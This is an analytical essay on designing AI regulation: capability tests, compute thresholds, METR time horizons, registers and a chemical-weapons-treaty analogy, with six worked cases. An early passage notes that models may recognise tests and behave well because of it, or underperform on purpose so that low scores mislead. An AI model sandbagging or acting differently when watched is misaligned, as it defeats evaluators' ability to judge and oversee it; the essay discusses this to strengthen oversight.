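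The result depends heavily on how hard testers work at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the best it can do by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined an automated test in which people and models designed RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, and the model had one million tokens, worth $50 at Anthropic's prices. The reviewers estimate that the people received two to ten times as many resources. They recommend giving the model more computation or showing how its score changes as computation increases. In the expert exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools, so that exercise may also have understated the model's ability.

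The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about Mythos 5.1, but the decision rested largely on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, including three for chemical weapons. The reviewers found no sign that outsiders had checked the result.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that this may be more common, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Good behaviour in a test is misleading evidence of a model's conduct if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. A model can also do badly on purpose, which makes a low score look the same as a real weakness. Giving the model more computation does not solve this problem, because it can still hold back.

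### Longer tasks and wider margins

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of about tenfold a year.

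To measure a model's time horizon, testers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it can do. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR then had, the plausible range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR has since added longer tasks, but someone has to establish how long each takes a person, which is slow and expensive for tasks that take several days. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it lacks the capacity to measure every model promptly and skips some releases.

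If a law applied to any model with a time horizon of at least 100 hours, a model family at 27 hours would reach the cut-off after about 1.9 doublings, or nearly seven months. But in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible systematic errors in human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors of up to that size could put the correct figure for a 27-hour model anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and could shift the date of crossing by more than four months either way. Counting failed human attempts alone would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The growth rate barely changed in any version of the analysis, so METR's measure is better evidence of how fast abilities are growing than of whether a particular model has passed a fixed threshold.

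Equal multiples of a time horizon also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

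Many dangerous abilities involve judgement, which is harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. CB-2 is more like these tasks than like coding, because no automatic check can establish that a plan for a novel weapon would work.

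### A cut-off inside the margin of error

A numerical cut-off does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold either. When Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 in September, it reported that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated an acceleration very close to that threshold. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

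Much depends on the words "sustained" and "attributable". Suppose AI caused 60% of the extra speed. Its share would be a 1.6-fold acceleration if the overall pace doubled, which is below the threshold, and 2.2-fold if the pace tripled, which is above it. METR's range includes both a doubling and a tripling. Outsiders cannot narrow that range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

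### The incentive not to look

If a law applies only to models with a demonstrated ability, a developer that tests for the ability may bring costly duties on itself. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that a thorough test would find the ability, and expects the resulting duties to cost $200 million in delays. Running the test then has an expected cost of $60 million, plus the price of the test itself. A developer that never runs the test avoids both costs, unless the law penalises skipping it. For the same reason, a developer has an incentive to choose a weak test over a strong one, and it can weaken a test without falsifying results by limiting the number of tokens or experts used.

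Anthropic has not behaved as this argument predicts. It announced that its models had reached CB-1, and it wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic sets its own thresholds and can change them. The August report describes revised thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. A company would find it harder to be candid if it faced binding duties or a rival that tested less.

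The remedy is to base the duty to test on something the developer cannot avoid learning, such as its own spending or training compute, and to base the heavier duties on the test results. ARI's proposal partly works this way. Each covered developer would have to explain how it tests for five kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and say which results would oblige it to act. Government examiners would run their own tests, which can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing. They would also inspect the company's practices, which can show that the developer never ran the test. The law could also presume that a model has the capability until the developer disproves it, as the EU does above its compute threshold.

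Outside testers help only if they are independent and have enough access. METR reviewed Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. A statute could give testers the right to publish their conclusions unedited, except for trade secrets and hazardous details.

### American checks before release in 2026

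The American government began intervening in model releases in 2026 without publishing a capability threshold. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

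Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* describes as two configurations. They share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so they would score the same on a test of the model's raw ability. If officials were worried about misuse by customers, they had more reason to stop Mythos than Fable, but the safeguards would hardly matter if the worry was theft of the model's parameters. A published trigger would show which of these concerns, if either, led to the order.

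ARI complains that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still declining to release information about the framework in early November. A developer cannot prepare for a test it knows nothing about, and competitors cannot tell whether officials treat them equally. Secrecy also gives developers more reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had admitted the dangers of an unprotected Mythos 5 shortly before the government acted. Nobody outside has established that the admission contributed to that decision, but other developers may respond by publishing less.

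Some of the test material should stay secret, because an attacker could learn from exact questions about weapons and developers could train their models to pass a known test. Neither concern requires the government to conceal which abilities it tests for, who decides, or how a company can appeal. ARI would allow emergency orders under criteria set in statute. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas the Anthropic withdrawal lasted 19 days.

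### "Precursor" traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. If a superintelligent system might escape control, a ban that applies only once the system exists comes too late, so the law has to name abilities that appear earlier.

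The earlier an ability appears, the more existing systems are likely to have it. Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). How far the objection holds for any trait depends on its wording. Consider three invented versions of one trait, the ability to improve AI systems:

| Wording | Would it cover present systems? |
|---|---|
| Can help people to improve an AI system | Yes, including ordinary coding assistants |
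| At least doubles the pace of AI research at its developer | Possibly, since METR's range for Anthropic includes a doubling |
| Can carry out AI research without people | Probably not, since METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could |

The broadest wording would outlaw much of the software industry's daily work, while the narrowest might take effect too late. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover fewer traits, but its drafters would still have to choose among wordings like these.

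Supporters of a pause may not think it a mistake to cover present systems, because they want to stop development before anyone knows which system is dangerous. They then disagree with the critics about policy as much as drafting. Broad wording would do less harm if developers of systems with the listed traits only had to notify the government and admit inspectors, who could then learn which traits precede danger.

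### "Capable of" in Geneva and in a law on general models

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text also uses capability as its test, but it has only three tasks to cover: identifying, selecting and engaging a target. There is no complete list of the tasks a general model can perform, so its developer can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. Even ARI's five kinds of risk each cover many separate abilities. ARI would let the regulator add new kinds, but until the regulator did so, a model that was dangerous in some other way would fall outside the five.

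A negative result is also more informative for a weapon than for a language model. If a drone has no camera or other sensor, an engineer can show from its parts that it cannot find a target by itself. A language model's failure on a weapons test shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and amount of computation used in that test. A statute should therefore require testers to record all three, and should let the result lapse after a few months or as soon as the developer gives the model substantially better tools.

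## A procedure for choosing and combining units, tried on six cases

Every unit leaves some dangerous cases outside the rule, so most drafters will need to combine two or three. They can do it in seven steps:

1. Name the harm and the last point at which someone can stop it.
2. List the units that exist before that point.
3. Put each unit through the five tests.
4. Choose the trigger, the duty-holder and the object of the duty separately.
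5. Add clauses against avoidance.
6. Decide who can revise the rule, how fast and on what evidence.
7. Try the draft on cases, harmless as well as dangerous.

Suppose an attacker uses a language model to find a way into a hospital's computers. If the attacker rents the model through its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests or close the account during the attack. But if the attacker has downloaded the model, the developer's last chance to intervene came when it released the parameters, and only the hospital's own defences remain. Companies often fail to carry out duties that start after a regulator has lost its leverage. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

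For the downloaded model, the units that exist before release are the chips, the training run, the model and the developer. The model's measured ability to break into computers tracks the harm best, but nobody can test it until late in training. A drafter can therefore use training compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which models carry heavier duties.

The best trigger also depends on what the legislature wants to achieve. Bommasani and colleagues would use headcount or revenue to spare start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, and the number of users to limit disruption across society. They warn against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

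In the hospital example, the trigger could be a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the duty-holder could be the developer, and the object of the duty could be the developer's decision to release the parameters. For the rented model, the object should also include how the developer handles customer accounts.

The last step needs harmless cases that are as similar as possible to the dangerous ones. For example, a firm that hospitals hire to test their defences may use the same model as the attacker and send it many of the same requests. A draft that doesn't distinguish between the two will mostly stop the testers, because they obey the law.

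### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a good model for combining units. Its drafters could not ban toxic chemicals altogether, because industry makes them for ordinary reasons. They also could not rely on a list alone, since chemists keep inventing new ones.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The type and amount of the chemical must also fit the purpose.

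Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists. A waterworks may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to gas people with it. A laboratory that studies antidotes can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not a few tonnes.

An inspector cannot see a purpose, so the treaty adds units that an inspector can check.

| Unit | Test | Consequence |
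|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical | Intended purpose, with type and amount | Ban, unless the purpose is permitted |
| Munition | Specifically designed to harm people by releasing such chemicals | Ban |
| Listed chemical | Named in one of three lists, or part of a named family | Declarations and inspections, strictest for chemicals with little or no peaceful use |
| Plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year at the site, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Declaration and possible inspection |

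OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a state may not use a poison just because the lists omit it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the tonnage limits. Inspectors also visit some plants that make nothing on the lists because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016).

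The treaty also has a slow process for changing its main text and a faster one for changing its lists. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments*, a change to the main text needs votes from a majority of all parties with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. For a change to the lists, the treaty's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it favours the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the official notice, about a year after the proposal. If a state objects, the question goes to the next conference of the parties.

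The lists have still lagged behind the poisons. They stayed the same from 1997 until after March 2018, when someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). Russia objected to the first proposal to list such agents and agreed only after other states accepted its own additions (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The new lists took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still unlisted. One description of a chemical family in that debate covered about 300 billion possible molecules, by Kelle's calculation, so even a very broad entry could miss a related chemical.

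Both poisonings broke the treaty, because murder is not a permitted purpose. A definition by purpose closes the legal gap, but enforcement still requires someone to prove the purpose. In October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia about the Navalny case, and Russia replied with documents that did not address their questions. The treaty allows a challenge inspection in such disputes, but states had not used it by the time Kelle wrote.

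An AI statute could copy this structure. It would ban anyone from building or supplying an AI system, whatever its design, for a purpose named in the statute, such as helping to kill many people. A regulator would keep a list of models and abilities that need testing. Developers above a certain capacity would have to register even if none of their models was on the list. Quantity would be hard to use as evidence of purpose, because a single copy of a model can serve both a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner, whereas no medical use requires tonnes of nerve agent. An inspector would have to look for other evidence, such as the data in the fine-tuning set, the tools connected to the model and the requests in its logs.

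### Catch-all controls and what the seller knows

Export law uses a similar combination. The EU lists dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and adds *catch-all* clauses for unlisted goods. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains that an unlisted item needs authorisation if someone intends it, even partly, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Another clause covers surveillance technology that buyers are likely to use for repression.

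These clauses depend on what the exporter knows. Under the basic rule for weapons, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it about the intended use, and must inform them if it finds out by itself. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Seven of the 27 had done so, and Belgium in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022).

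If a catch-all clause covers only what a seller knows, sellers are safer not asking questions. A suspicion test removes some of that advantage, but it makes small firms judge their customers' motives. Neither test works well when goods pass through several resellers. The Nvidia part in Russia's V2U drone arrived inside a Chinese-made mini-computer, so its first seller may have had no reason to suspect anything. A catch-all clause is therefore useful alongside a performance limit but would be a poor replacement for it.

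### Adding up related companies and training runs

An *aggregation clause* applies a threshold to the combined total of related things. The chemical treaty's 200-tonne limit, for example, applies to the total amount of unlisted organic chemicals that a site makes.

BIS, the American export-control office, wrote such a clause for companies in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and the clause extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It added their stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. BIS suspended the clause that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay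 to the US-China trade truce.

While the clause is suspended, BIS has to name related firms one at a time. On 23 November 2026 it listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). A new subsidiary with a different name would need another listing. The clause would spare officials that work, but every exporter would have to investigate who owns its customers. The suspension suggests that the clause's wide reach also causes diplomatic problems.

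For training, a clause could add together all runs that contribute parameters or private data to one model, if the companies behind them share an owner or act in concert. Three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each starting from the previous result, would count as 1.2 × 10^25. The EU's counting rules already do much of this. They leave out the training of a teacher model, and a drafter who wanted to include it would need a minimum threshold for student models. Otherwise a tiny program that sorts email would have 5 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total because the model that labelled its examples took that much compute to train.

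### Presumptions and registers

A *rebuttable presumption* is treated as true unless someone proves otherwise, so its main effect is to decide who collects the evidence. The EU uses one for models above 10^25 FLOP. Under American export rules, chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled if the chip's designer has no approved or authorised status. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule left these firms fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

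Presumptions work well when the company has the facts and the regulator does not. They are harsh when the proof may not exist, as when a developer has to show that a model lacks unexpected abilities. The rule should therefore specify what evidence is enough, set a deadline for the regulator's decision, and state whether the duties apply until the regulator decides.

None of these tools helps with a model that the regulator has never heard of. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield first put forward with two colleagues in July 2023. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, training data and compute, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered. The suggested threshold was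 just above GPT-4, because Hadfield wanted the register to cover models the government did not yet know about, whether or not the risk began at that level.

Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check a worker's right to work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register. It would also let the government quickly cut a model off from its lawful customers by suspending its registration, if buyers' software could check the register continually. Similarly, Carpenter and Ezell point out that health insurers pay only for recognised treatments, which makes it hard to sell an unapproved drug on any scale.

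Carpenter and Ezell also explain why a register of models would be harder to run than a register of drugs. Regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because those patients all took the same molecule. But fine-tuning and new surrounding software can change a model's risks, so a report about one version may be of little use in judging the next. A register could give each modified version a number linked to that of the model it was built from, but the drafter would still have to decide how big a change needs a new number.

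Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents, which would link each agent to a person or company that a court can reach. If the law later let agents own property and make contracts themselves, the register would record the agent's own identity and assets. A business about to sign a contract with an agent could use the register to find out whom it could sue. The register would do little about an agent that breaks into a network, because the agent can do that without showing its registration.

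### Precise rules and broad standards

"Above 10^25 FLOP" is a precise rule, and "take reasonable care" is a broad standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the better choice depends partly on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to research and write and $1,000 each time a company applies it, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $20,000 in legal advice each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 95 uses.

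Employers that buy hiring tools would pass that number almost at once, so they need precise rules. If five to ten frontier developers each applied the law once a year, they would take roughly 10 to 19 years to reach it. A standard suits the developers better because a precise rule would be out of date long before then.

Standards are also harder to avoid than precise limits. Nvidia could design the A800 to stay within the limit because it knew exactly where the limit was. But a company under a vague standard cannot be sure it is complying, and officials can apply the standard unevenly, which is the complaint about the unpublished American criteria for releasing models. Standards also take many people to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and no AI regulator has nearly that many.

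A statute can use both, for example by requiring reasonable care from every developer and letting the regulator publish detailed steps that count as compliance. Small firms would follow the steps, and a firm with an unusual system could defend a different approach. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give the detailed work to competing private companies. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make biological weapons easier to develop than existing tools do. Licensed companies would turn that outcome into technical requirements and check that developers met them. Developers would be tempted to hire the most lenient company, so the scheme depends on the government's ability to judge these companies and withdraw their licences.

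### Six cases

The six cases use these assumptions:

- **Drone.** It can fly only to a target that its pilot has marked, until an update lets it choose.
- **Distilled model.** A developer trains it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using text from an unreleased teacher of 5 × 10^25, and sells it in Europe.
- **Team.** A hundred specialised models of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each search computer networks for weaknesses together.
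- **Research model.** An established American laboratory trains it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it for its own research.
- **Hiring tool.** A European supplier builds it on another company's model, which is above the EU threshold.
- **Foreign model.** Anyone can download it, and its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, like DeepSeek's V3.

| Unit and rule | Drone | Distilled model | Team | Research model | Hiring tool | Foreign model |
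|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: US export limits | No | No | No | No | No | Slow its developer |
| Training run: EU threshold of 10^25 | No | No | No | Unsettled | Underlying model only | No |
| Model: EU general-purpose duties | No | Yes | No | Unsettled | Underlying model only | On paper |
| Capability: an imagined law on hacking ability | No | If tested | If tested together | If tested | No | On paper |
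| AI system: EU high-risk list | No | No | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| Weapon: Geneva paragraph 25 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Use: laws on attacks, hacking and discrimination | Yes | If misused | If misused | If misused | Yes | If misused |
| Company: the three state laws | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

**The drone.** Paragraph 25 applies to the drone as soon as it is updated, but the army's lawyers may not hear about the update. A second trigger could require the supplier to report any update that adds a type of target or removes the pilot's confirmation. If the supplier issues 50 updates a year and three of them do this, reviewing those three at ten working days each would take 30 working days, compared with 500 for all 50.

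European documentation duties apply to the distilled model, but the heavier safety duties apply only if the Commission designates it. A second trigger could cover any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP whose developer deliberately generated training data with a model above 10^25 FLOP. The trigger needs the word "deliberately" because AI now produces so much of the text on the web that almost any new model may have learned from some of it. Developers would have to keep records of where their data came from, and some would pay to test harmless models.

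No unit reliably covers the team of small models before it does damage. Even if regulators added up the models' training compute, the total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. A second trigger could require anyone who runs agents on other people's networks to report them, so that testers could examine the assembled team. The burden would fall almost entirely on honest security firms, because criminals would not report themselves.

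The state laws cover the unreleased research model, but only because of its developer's revenue. A second trigger, at the start of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, would also cover a start-up without revenue. It would require the developer to secure its network and report any loss of control. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, whereas a thief could use an unreleased model. Few companies make such large runs, so the paperwork would be limited. The greater drawback is that the regulator would hold secrets worth stealing and would need security as strong as the developer's.

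**The hiring tool.** The EU's high-risk list fits this case best, and discrimination law already applies. The weak point is that the supplier of the underlying model can avoid helping the tool's developer by excluding recruitment in its terms. A second trigger could require the supplier to help any customer that builds a high-risk tool. It could cheaply give every customer the same documentation, but the cost of giving each one access for testing would rise with the number of customers, and suppliers would pass that cost on.

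The developer of the foreign open-weight model might ignore every duty in the table, so the rules would need a second trigger for domestic businesses that host the model or build it into products. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads such a model for its own use should have to check a register. She considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models, although by Epoch AI's estimate and the 6ND formula the largest Llama 3.1 took more compute to train than GPT-4. If the developer did not register the model, a hosting company could register it and pay for the tests. A $500,000 test would cost $500 each if 1,000 businesses shared it, but the first business to register the model would pay the full amount unless the law made the others contribute. The second trigger would not cover someone who runs the model at home to commit a crime.

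### Signs that a unit is failing

Clustering just under a threshold is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose developers release six models between 8 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP in one year and five between 10 and 12 × 10^24. Two years later the counts are 14 and three. Similar budgets might explain some of the change, but officials should ask the developers of the 14 models how they chose the size of their training runs. They can do this only if developers below the threshold also report their figures. Moving the threshold will probably move the cluster too, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold value.

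A rise in exemptions is harder to interpret. If the share of registered hiring tools that claim an exemption under the AI Act went from 20% to 60%, suppliers might have made their tools narrower, as lawmakers hoped, or they might only have rewritten the tools' descriptions. An authority could test 30 randomly chosen exempt tools. If most of them ranked applicants in practice, the wording of the exemption would need to change.

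Incidents outside the rule's scope are the most serious sign, and a badly designed reporting system will miss them. If only developers covered by the rule have to report, nearly every reported incident will involve a covered model, and the rule will seem complete. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with reportable events defined by the harm. This can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to list. They would begin with a narrow set of harms so that trivial reports do not make the serious ones harder to find, and they caution that even compulsory systems can miss many events.

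A regulator can then work out what share of the serious incidents involved something the rule does not cover, and what those incidents had in common. If they all involved models slightly below the threshold, lowering it may be enough. If they were more like the drone strike at Zaporizhzhia, the rule needs a different unit.
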